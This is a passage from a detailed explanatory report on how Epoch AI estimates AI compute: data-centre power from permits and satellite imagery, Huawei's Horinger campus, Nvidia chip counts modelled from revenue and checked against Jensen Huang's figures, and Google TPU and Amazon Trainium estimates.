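Air-quality permits are a second source of evidence. American data centres normally need one for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and capacity. Their total capacity is often close to the building's peak demand, although some of the largest new sites have much less backup. Builders, grid operators and owners also publish their own figures. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

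Data centre owners sometimes disclose which chips a building contains. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes that it contains the chips its owner was buying about a quarter earlier. Under this assumption, a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 would contain Nvidia B200s.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. Cooling capacity estimates based on equipment specifications alone could be off by a factor of 2. Where other evidence was available for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

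The factor of 1.4 also doesn't include errors from misidentifying the chips. Blackwell chips provide about 75% more H100e per megawatt than H100s do, so assuming the wrong chip can throw off a compute estimate more than a typical error in the power does.

Estimates from satellite images depend heavily on the analyst identifying equipment correctly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. When the Epoch AI team first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model cannot be used on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans on the outside.

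By late 2026 the dataset contained 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch's own chip sales dataset, so an error in that total would also change the coverage estimate. The two datasets also draw on each other. Evidence from data centres helps Epoch estimate how many chips xAI and Amazon own, and ownership estimates help it identify the chips in data centres. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch uses only ownership figures that were not derived from data centres.

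The new dataset has much higher coverage than the earlier census, partly because owners cannot hide a building by not disclosing it. Amazon and Google were nearly absent from the earlier company comparison, but they own two of the five largest sites by compute in the new dataset, with 818,000 and 637,000 H100e. The new dataset mainly misses sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a good deal of compute. It is no better suited to estimating national shares, because Epoch AI deliberately accepts smaller sites outside the United States and permits are often harder to find there.

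### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method because American-style permits are not available and the chips are not Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e. The analysts left out the North Zone, one of the site's three zones, because it has too little cooling for AI work.

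The analysts used small details in satellite images to judge whether each building was running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. On 5 March 2026, water vapour hung over the cooling towers of Building 1. Building 4 had its towers by then, but no vapour was visible and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it. By 12 May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so they added it to the total.

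| Building | Running from | IT power added | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | December 2026 (projected) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| 6 | February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

The cooling equipment indicates how much power the buildings could use if full. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a press account of Epoch's analysis, the cooling of the first four buildings in the table could support 286 megawatts. The site's substation can deliver 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, both reasonably close to that figure. Epoch then multiplies the 286 megawatts by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area, to get about 217 megawatts for the four buildings, including 170 for the three already running.

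Huawei's chip sales, adjusted for the delay between sale and installation, suggest which chips are inside. Xataka reports roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is rated at 0.76 times the speed of an H100, so the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs make up the rest of the total. For Building 6, Epoch AI assumes 76,000 of a newer Huawei chip rated at only about half an H100, which is why that building would add a lot of power but little compute.

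The largest site in the dataset by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the former xAI. Epoch AI puts it at 1.112 million H100e and 946 megawatts. It has nearly 14 times Horinger's compute because it has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. Outside evidence supports the second factor. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia's rival to a system built from 910Cs has 2.6 times as much computing speed per watt. This supports the conversion from power to compute, but not the estimate of Horinger's power.

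Xataka concludes from Epoch's analysis that chips, rather than electricity, are the bottleneck for China's data centres. The partly empty racks and the low output per megawatt fit this view. But the occupancy figure is for the whole area, and one Huawei campus is weak evidence about a country whose companies also use Nvidia chips at other sites. The comparison between the two sites is much more reliable. Horinger would still have only 10% of Colossus 2's compute if Epoch's power figure for it were too low by a factor of 1.4, and slightly less than 10% if every rack were full.

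## Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue, January 2026

The AI Chip Sales dataset, which Epoch AI uses for its world total, depends mainly on a model of Nvidia's sales. Epoch is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other chip designer, because Nvidia publishes its AI computing revenue and has disclosed a few unit totals that can be used to check the estimates.

In their 2024 estimate, You and Owen had treated all the chips sold in a period as one type. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe a model that handles each type of chip and each quarter separately:

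units = compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of revenue ÷ average selling price

Compute revenue is what Nvidia earns from AI chips and the machines that contain them, as reported in its quarterly accounts. The hardware share is the part of that revenue that pays for physical equipment. The chip's share of revenue is the part that comes from one type of chip, such as the H20, and is based mostly on remarks by Nvidia's executives. The average selling price comes from press reports and analysts. Only compute revenue is a published figure, so the quality of the count depends on the other three inputs.

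### From the accounts to one chip's revenue

Nvidia's data-centre division sells all its mainstream AI chips, but not its gaming cards or its chips for cars. Nvidia splits the division's revenue into compute and networking, and Epoch AI uses only the compute part.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% (assumed) |
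| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Epoch had no explicit breakdown for the first of these years, so it assumed that compute made up 75%. An error in this assumption would matter little, because 81% of the compute revenue in the table dates from February 2024 or later.

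Compute revenue also includes AI software and DGX Cloud, a service that rents out computing power. Together they brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, so Epoch sets hardware's share of compute revenue at 95–99%. Excluding DGX Cloud leaves few chips uncounted, because Nvidia mostly runs it on chips it has sold to other companies and rents back.

Nvidia does not consistently publish revenue by type of chip, but its executives comment on the mix when they present quarterly results. In the quarter to January 2025, the new Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, they made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue. For the quarter after that, Nvidia said only that the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip with more memory, had sold in the "tens of billions" of dollars, which Epoch took to be perhaps half of all Blackwell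 revenue. Some of the shares are therefore close to disclosed figures, while others depend on how Epoch interpreted a vague phrase.

The Hopper chips sold outside China, the H100 and its successor the H200, made up about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 and 15–20% in the first half of 2025. Epoch counts the two together because Nvidia never reported them separately.

For China, Nvidia made slower chips that complied with the export rules of the time. Epoch attributes about 20% of revenue to the A800 and H800 from late 2022 until the United States banned them in October 2023, close to China's 19% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in that period. It attributes about 13% to the H20 from February 2024 until the April 2025 ban. Errors in the H20's share have a disproportionate effect on the chip count because the H20 is cheap. In 2024, a dollar of H20 revenue represented 2.3 times as many chips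 as a dollar of H100 revenue.

The H20 figures can be checked against analysts' estimates, reported by Reuters, of about 1 million chips for 2024. Thirteen per cent of fiscal 2025's compute revenue, less a few per cent for software and cloud, is about $12.9 billion. At $12,200 a chip, that is 1.06 million H20s. The Reuters report is also part of the evidence for the price, so the agreement mainly supports the 13% share.

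### How Epoch sets the prices

Epoch AI gives each chip a price range and, where prices fell over time, a range for each year. The middle values below are geometric means, the square root of the product of the low and high prices. The geometric mean is the natural centre if the true price is as likely to be above it by some factor, such as 1.2, as below it by the same factor.

| Chip | Price range | Middle |
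|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

These are averages over all buyers. Hyperscalers pay less, which Epoch AI allows for when it divides the chips among owners.

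The H100 has the most price reports, and they disagree partly because some are for a bare chip and others are for a chip's share of a server. In March 2024, CNBC gave a range of $25,000 to $40,000 without making clear which it meant. SemiAnalysis put the bare chip at $20,000 to $23,000 later that year. Public listings for whole servers came to around $35,000 per chip. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and at $10 to $20 a gigabyte the extra memory costs about $1,000. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times what a part costs, and the H200 should sell for about $4,000 more than the H100. Epoch's ranges for 2024 and 2025 are somewhat higher than the reports for the H100 alone.

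For Blackwell chips, the price of a complete rack of 72 is better evidence. SemiAnalysis put a rack of B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 a chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 a chip. But a rack also contains networking equipment, and Nvidia books that part of the price as networking revenue, so dividing compute revenue by the full price per chip would give too few chips. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue in the quarter Epoch looked at, which is a rough upper limit for the deduction. Taking 18% off the SemiAnalysis prices gives $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch arrived at $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

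Epoch had less evidence for the B300's price, so it added 10–20% to the price of the B200. HSBC's estimate for a rack of B300s was 15% higher than for a rack of B200s, and the reasoning used for the H200 implies that the B300's roughly 100 gigabytes of extra memory would add about $6,000. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 a chip, but it is not a large buyer of AI hardware, so it probably paid more than most.

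### One quarter worked through

Nvidia's compute revenue was $43.0 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, according to a copy of the company's commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress put revenue from Hopper chips at about $2 billion and H20 sales at about $50 million. She said B300 systems had contributed about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

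If the $2 billion includes the H20s and everything else was Blackwell, the B300's share of compute revenue is two-thirds of $41 billion ÷ $43 billion, or 63.6%. With a hardware share of 97%, the formula gives:

$43.0 billion × 0.97 × 0.636 ÷ $43,200 ≈ 615,000 B300s

The other rows are calculated the same way. The last two columns show the count if each price is at the top or the bottom of its range.

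| Chip | Share of compute revenue | Units at middle price | Units at highest price | Units at lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 63.6% | 615,000 | 541,000 | 698,000 |
| B200 | 31.8% | 356,000 | 316,000 | 402,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 4.5% | 73,000 | 63,000 | 85,000 |
| H20 | 0.1% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1,048,000 | 924,000 | 1,190,000 |

So Nvidia sold about 1.05 million AI chips in three months, or between 0.92 and 1.19 million if every price is wrong in the same direction. At 2.53 H100e each, the Blackwell chips alone come to nearly 2.5 million H100e. An earlier estimate by You and Owen put everything Nvidia sold in the ten quarters to July 2024 at about 3 million H100e. The B300 makes up about 60% of the quarter's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* likewise reported that the B300 accounted for most of the capacity Nvidia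 was selling.

The split of Blackwell revenue between B200 and B300 hardly affects the chip count, because their prices are so similar. If each had brought in half of that revenue, the count would rise by about 2%. Moving the hardware share to either end of its range also changes the count by 2%.

The published intervals are wider than the price ranges alone would suggest. Epoch AI reports that most intervals in the dataset, across all designers, span a factor of about two. In a sample record from the documentation by You and colleagues, estimated A100 sales in early 2022 are 147,645, with a 90% interval from 113,423 to 191,482. The top of that interval is 1.7 times the bottom, while the A100's price range spans a factor of 1.5. Price is thus the main source of the uncertainty, and most of the rest presumably comes from the chip's share of revenue. Epoch leaves many estimates unrounded, despite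 the uncertainty, because adding rounded figures would introduce small errors.

### Servers, cheaper chips and the calendar

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside finished servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for ordinary processors, circuit boards and power supplies. A server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight chips alone, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. By another estimate, from 2023, such servers made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Together these suggest that 5% or 6% of that revenue came from parts other than the AI chips, some of which would count as networking. Other companies assemble most of the remaining servers, and the parts they add don't appear in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch doesn't model the server business separately, but sets its price ranges wide enough to cover the effect.

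The L40 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in early 2023 and is less powerful than the H100. Little is known about its sales. Epoch sets them to zero, so its model counts any L40 revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At that year's H100 price, sales of that size would make the model overstate the number of H100s by 65,000 to 98,000, or about 2% of all the Hopper chips it counts.

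Nvidia's quarters also end about four weeks after calendar quarters. To convert sales to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate within each of its quarters. In the quarter worked through above, 65 of the 91 days fell before October, so Epoch AI assigns 71% of the chips, or about 750,000, to the third calendar quarter and the rest to the fourth. Compute revenue had grown 27% from the previous quarter, so sales were probably speeding up within the quarter too, and assuming a constant rate would then date some chips too early. This doesn't affect the running total at the end of each Nvidia quarter.

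### The test against Huang's figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the company's most useful unit figures at a conference in Washington in October 2025. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs and expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and next-generation Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. Huang put the Hopper generation's total at 4 million chips and $100 billion. All these figures exclude sales to China but would include chips later smuggled there.

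The 6 million GPUs are 3 million chips, because Huang counted each of the two silicon dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU. Epoch AI points out that the small print on his slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". By that count, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips contains 144 GPUs.

Nvidia's revenue also implies that the figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts each chip twice. Blackwell's compute revenue in the four quarters to October 2025 cannot have exceeded about $122 billion, which is its $11 billion from the first quarter plus all of Nvidia's compute revenue from the next three. If Nvidia had sold 6 million chips, they would average about $20,000 each, less than the price of an H100. The double counting also exaggerates the increase over the Hopper generation. The 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs are five times Huang's figure for Hopper, but they amount to 10 million chips,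 which is only two and a half times that figure.

| Generation | Huang, through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |

The Hopper figures agree within rounding (4.3 million and 4 million), but they are not fully independent. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug in its code that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended and the chip count too low. With the bug fixed, the estimate exceeded the number of Hoppers Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back close to its earlier value. The agreement therefore shows that plausible prices can reproduce Huang's number, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

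Huang's dollar figure fits less well. His $100 billion for 4 million chips comes to $25,000 a chip, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's compute revenue to these Hoppers. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. Huang may have rounded $126 billion to $100 billion. Some of the difference could also be revenue from servers, software or the L40, although the L40 is unlikely to have brought in close to $20 billion.

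The Blackwell comparison is a better test, because Epoch doesn't mention Huang's unit total among its reasons for the Blackwell price ranges. The modelled 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which is 15% too low compared with Huang's 6 million. Rounding can't account for the gap, because the head of a listed company would hardly round 5.1 million up to 6 million.

Epoch first suggests that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The missing 460,000 chips would have cost about $18 billion at the model's average Blackwell price, but Hopper's share of revenue from February to October 2025 was only $12 billion to $16 billion. Moving all of that revenue to Blackwell would still not close the gap, and Kress's remarks make clear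 that Hopper chips were still selling.

Another possibility is that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper variants. Epoch uses the price of Blackwell chips sold with Nvidia's CPUs. Chips sold without CPUs cost somewhat less, and a weaker model, the B100, costs less still. But most Blackwell chips seem to be sold in racks of 72, which include CPUs. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of these racks a week. At $2 million to $3 million per rack, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion a quarter, compared with total data-centre revenue of $41 billion in the following quarter.

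The last possible explanation is that Epoch's Blackwell prices are too high in general. At the middle prices, the modelled chips correspond to about $100 billion in revenue, or $39,400 each. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,400. That is near the bottom of the B200's price range and below the B300's, but broadly in line with the lower of the analysts' estimates. At HSBC's rack prices, the $100 billion would buy 2.6 million chips with no deduction for networking, or 3.2 million with the full 18% deducted. The main explanation is therefore probably that actual prices were somewhat below Epoch's, though the cheaper variants may also have contributed. Epoch considered its result close enough and did not try to resolve the difference. The gap represents up to 1.2 million H100e of computing power, slightly more than all of Colossus 2.

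It is also unclear which months Huang's figure of 6 million covers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia shipped them over four quarters, a period that includes nearly all Blackwell sales up to then. CRN gives the period as "so far this year". If Huang left out the quarter ending in January 2025, the model's comparable figure falls by about 300,000 chips, and the shortfall grows from 15% to about 25%.

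Huang's unit figures need this check because they do not always refer to deliveries. In March 2025 his slides showed Nvidia selling over 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs to the four largest American cloud companies that year, according to Manufacturing Dive (2025). Even if he was counting dies, two to a chip, the 1.8 million chips would have cost at least $59 billion at Epoch's prices. Nvidia's total Blackwell revenue up to the end of April was only about $35 billion, so the figure must have included orders Nvidia had not yet filled.

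### After October 2025

Nvidia's later statements are less useful for counting chips because they are in dollars. At its main conference in 2026, Huang said he saw at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027, according to Nvidia (2026). Converting that to chips would require a price for Rubin. His October forecast of $500 billion for 10 million chips works out to $50,000 each, but that isn't a Rubin price because it averages two generations and may include networking.

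Epoch's model of Nvidia's sales uses accounts through October 2025. Extended to the end of that year, it estimates that the world's stock includes roughly 10 million Nvidia chips, or 13 million H100e. Nvidia's data-centre revenue later reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

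If compute still made up 84% of that revenue, and the average chip cost as much as a B300, Nvidia sold about 2 million chips in those three months. This estimate is much rougher than the one for the same quarter of 2025. Nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from Rubin systems in their first quarter of production shipments, and each Rubin chip may cost considerably more than a B300. Nvidia also reported strong demand for its Vera processors, which it now sells separately from its AI chips. The model counts revenue from these separate sales as hardware revenue, even though none of it comes from AI chips, so a hardware share of 95–99% would be too high for late 2026. The size of the error depends on how many of these processors Nvidia sells.

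## Counting the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

Nvidia publishes its AI computing revenue, and analysts know roughly what it charges. For every other designer in Epoch AI's sales dataset, at least one of these numbers is missing. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so they have little or no chip revenue. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors. Only outside counts exist for Huawei, and they differ by a factor of four. Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, publishes how many units it sells, but not how many of them are AI chips. Epoch therefore uses a different method for each company.

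### Google: Broadcom's revenue and a cost model

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, so Broadcom records Google's spending on TPUs as revenue. Epoch AI narrows that revenue down in two steps.

| Broadcom's fiscal year | AI chip revenue | Custom chips only | Google's part |
|---|---|---|---|
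| 2024 | $12.2 billion | $8–8.5 billion | $7–7.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20 billion | about $13 billion | about $12 billion |

The first step removes networking products from Broadcom's AI revenue. Broadcom's executives have said that custom chips make up 65–70% of that revenue. The second step subtracts spending by customers other than Google. In 2024 the only other main customer was Meta, which disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta had to disclose this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. If some of that money went to products other than custom chips, Google's share was slightly larger than this subtraction implies.

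Epoch used several methods to estimate how much of Broadcom's 2025 custom-chip revenue came from Google. Google's capital expenditure grew by about 75%, and if its TPU spending grew as fast, it came to $12–13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue give roughly $12 billion, and other analysts' models give $11–13 billion. The top of these ranges is unlikely because it would leave none of the revenue to come from Meta.

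Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch estimates what one costs to make. Its bill-of-materials model adds up four parts. The cost of the logic die depends on the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the proportion of dies that work. The cost of the memory depends on its generation and capacity. TSMC's packaging comes next, followed by a group of smaller items such as power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing. Epoch then adds Broadcom's profit:

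price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after subtracting production costs. Epoch thinks Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is probably around 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%.

For the TPUv7, the model gives a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500, with a middle value of about $5,030. At that middle value, Google would pay $10,060 per chip if the margin were 50% and $14,370 if it were 65%. Epoch's median price of $12,000 corresponds to a margin of about 58%. The margin affects the price more than the production cost does. Raising the margin from 50% to 65% increases the price by 43%, while going from the lowest production cost to the highest increases it by 20%.

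The evidence for the margin is mostly indirect. Early in 2024, Tan said the custom-chip business could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 the company said custom chips earned lower margins than the rest of its business, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50%, and his answer implied roughly 60–65%. A 75% margin would imply a TPUv7 price of $20,100 and a 45% margin a price of $9,100, so chip counts based on these two margins would differ by more than a factor of two.

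Outside estimates of the price are a useful check.

| TPU version | Production cost | Epoch AI's median price | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000 |

The $8,000 estimate for the v7 comes from the research firm whose figures for the three older versions closely match Epoch's. At Epoch's middle estimate of production cost, that price would leave a margin of only 37%, well below anything Broadcom or UBS has suggested. Either the firm assumed a much lower production cost or its price estimate is too low.

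Estimating the chip count also requires knowing which versions Google bought, because their prices differ so much. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 TPUv7s or 244,000 v6es. Google doesn't disclose which versions it orders in a given quarter, so Epoch relies on launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. These sources indicate that TPU production switches from one version to the next with little overlap, whereas Nvidia's transitions usually take several quarters. Small TPUs for running models and larger ones for training are made in parallel, and each line switches versions on its own schedule.

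These assumptions have a large effect on the compute estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the production mix and margins were revised on 29 January 2026 after feedback from experts. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and total spending by about 3%, but it raised computing capacity by 36%, mainly because it assumed that newer versions entered production faster. An analyst who knew Google's spending exactly could therefore still misjudge its compute by a wide margin. Estimates for individual TPU versions can also be quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the estimate for an old version, the v4i, in late 2022 is 20,656 chips, with a 90% interval of 12,558 to 31,242. The top of that interval is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for Nvidia's A100 earlier that year.

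TPUs are also much cheaper than Nvidia's chips for the same rated speed. Per H100e, the TPUv7 costs Google about $5,150, while a B300 costs about $17,100 at Epoch's middle price. Part of the gap arises because the TPU figure covers only the chip module, while Nvidia's average includes some server parts. But one of the 2024 estimates was clearly wrong to assume that a dollar buys the same compute from both suppliers.

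### TPU shipments in 2026

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000. Their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, so the average third-quarter chip was worth about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a TPUv7. Rounding could explain this small difference, but Broadcom had also started shipping a newer version, the TPU v8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

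Broadcom's accounts provide a rough check on the count of 800,000 TPUs. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended in early August. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* reports that custom chips made up 73% of that, or $12.2 billion. At $12,000 each, the TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of the custom-chip revenue. That is close to the 78% share HSBC had forecast for Google in 2026, so the count looks reasonable.

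The figures match less well if the 800,000 chips were shipped from July to September. Broadcom expected AI revenue of $21.7 billion in its following quarter, so its custom-chip revenue for that period was probably closer to $15 billion. The TPUs would then account for only about 65% of that revenue, unless their average price was well above $12,000.

Broadcom's revenue has also become less useful for estimating Google's spending, because Google is no longer the only buyer of TPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, around 400,000 bought outright and 600,000 rented from Google. Toyo Keizai describes Anthropic as having overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer. An analyst counting TPUs in 2026 has to add the two companies' purchases, so the total no longer covers only Google's own chips.

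Some full-year forecasts are much higher than these quarterly figures suggest. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives about 4 million TPUs for 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 2 million, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives 4.3 million. Even if Broadcom shipped as many in the first quarter as in the second, it would have to ship over 2.2 million in the fourth to reach 4 million. That is nearly three times the third quarter's total, but Broadcom expected its AI revenue to grow by only about 30% from one quarter to the next. The forecasts may count chips at an earlier stage of production or include TPUs that Google makes with other partners; if not, they are probably too high.

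### Amazon: 2.5 million chips, then 1.4 million

Amazon designs its Trainium chips through a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs. It pays its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, much less generously than Google pays Broadcom, and no supplier's accounts are as informative as Broadcom's. Epoch AI therefore first estimated Amazon's chip count from its data center buildings, arriving at about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in early January 2026. On 5 February, Amazon said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch adopted that figure in March. Its first estimate had been about 1.8 times the reported number, an overcount of 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e.

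The original estimate relied on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch tracks two of the sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's statements. At the end of 2025 it put 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the Indiana site and 320,000 at the Mississippi one, or about 1.03 million in total. The rest of the calculation scales this up:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips)

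After the correction, Epoch AI published a version of the model that sets the first share at 70–85% and the second at 60–90%. Its median result is 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so the disclosed number is inside the interval but near the bottom. Recalculating with fixed values shows how sensitive the result is.

| Assumptions | Chips at the sites | Sites' share of all Trainium2 chips | Total |
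|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares in the middle (77.5% and 75%) | 1.03 million | 58% | 1.78 million |
| Both shares at their lowest (70% and 60%) | 1.03 million | 42% | 2.46 million |
| Both shares at their highest (85% and 90%) | 1.03 million | 77% | 1.35 million |
| Middle shares, Mississippi excluded | 714,000 | 58% | 1.23 million |

If both shares are at the bottom of their ranges, the result is almost exactly the original 2.5 million. For the total to be 1.4 million with the same number of chips at the two sites, those sites must have held 74% of all Trainium2 chips. With the middle shares, a total of 1.4 million would mean the sites held only about 814,000 chips, 21% fewer than Epoch estimated.

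Some evidence suggests that the shares were too low. Amazon said its revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the Rainier sites had come online. That growth multiplied revenue by 2.5, so 60% of the quarter's revenue was new. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more chips than Amazon's own services did. Either fact makes a combined share of 42% unlikely. Epoch calls its range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess".

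But the site count may also have been too high. Epoch's corrected timeline assigns about 300,000 Trainium2 chips to 2024 and 450,000 to the first half of 2025, so Amazon had received about 750,000 by the middle of 2025. Epoch's estimate for the two Rainier sites at that date is also 750,000. Both figures can be right only if every Trainium2 chip was at those two sites, but according to SemiAnalysis's figures, Anthropic already had some elsewhere. Either the chips were delivered earlier than the timeline suggests or the sites held fewer of them. Amazon said in October that the Indiana site had "nearly" 500,000 chips, and it has not officially confirmed that the Mississippi site uses Trainium2 at all. The two sites most likely had somewhat fewer chips than Epoch thought, but a considerably larger share of the total.

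In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding Epoch's figure of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million, a more accurate total than the extrapolation produced. Its accuracy is partly luck, because the forecast was made early in the year and counts production rather than deliveries, but it shows that supply-chain figures can be a useful check on estimates based on buildings.

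Amazon's figure is also ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and if it means running, more chips had been delivered. The figure also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December, so some of the chips may have arrived after the year ended. These two effects work in opposite directions, and Epoch suggests they might add about 10% uncertainty. Amazon said "over" 1.4 million on the earnings call, but the number was probably below 1.5 million, since Amazon would likely have given that figure if it could.

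The disclosure covers only Trainium2, which comes to about 920,000 H100e. Epoch leaves out the newer Trainium3 because Amazon has given no volumes and the only figure available was Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 chips for 2025. Estimates of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips delivered in 2024 range from 200,000, based on a chart by SemiAnalysis, to about a million, based on Omdia's total for all Amazon chips. These older chips have only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. Even a million of them would make up less than a fifth of the computing capacity of Amazon's own chips, which limits the effect of this fivefold disagreement on the total.

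### AMD: splitting one revenue figure

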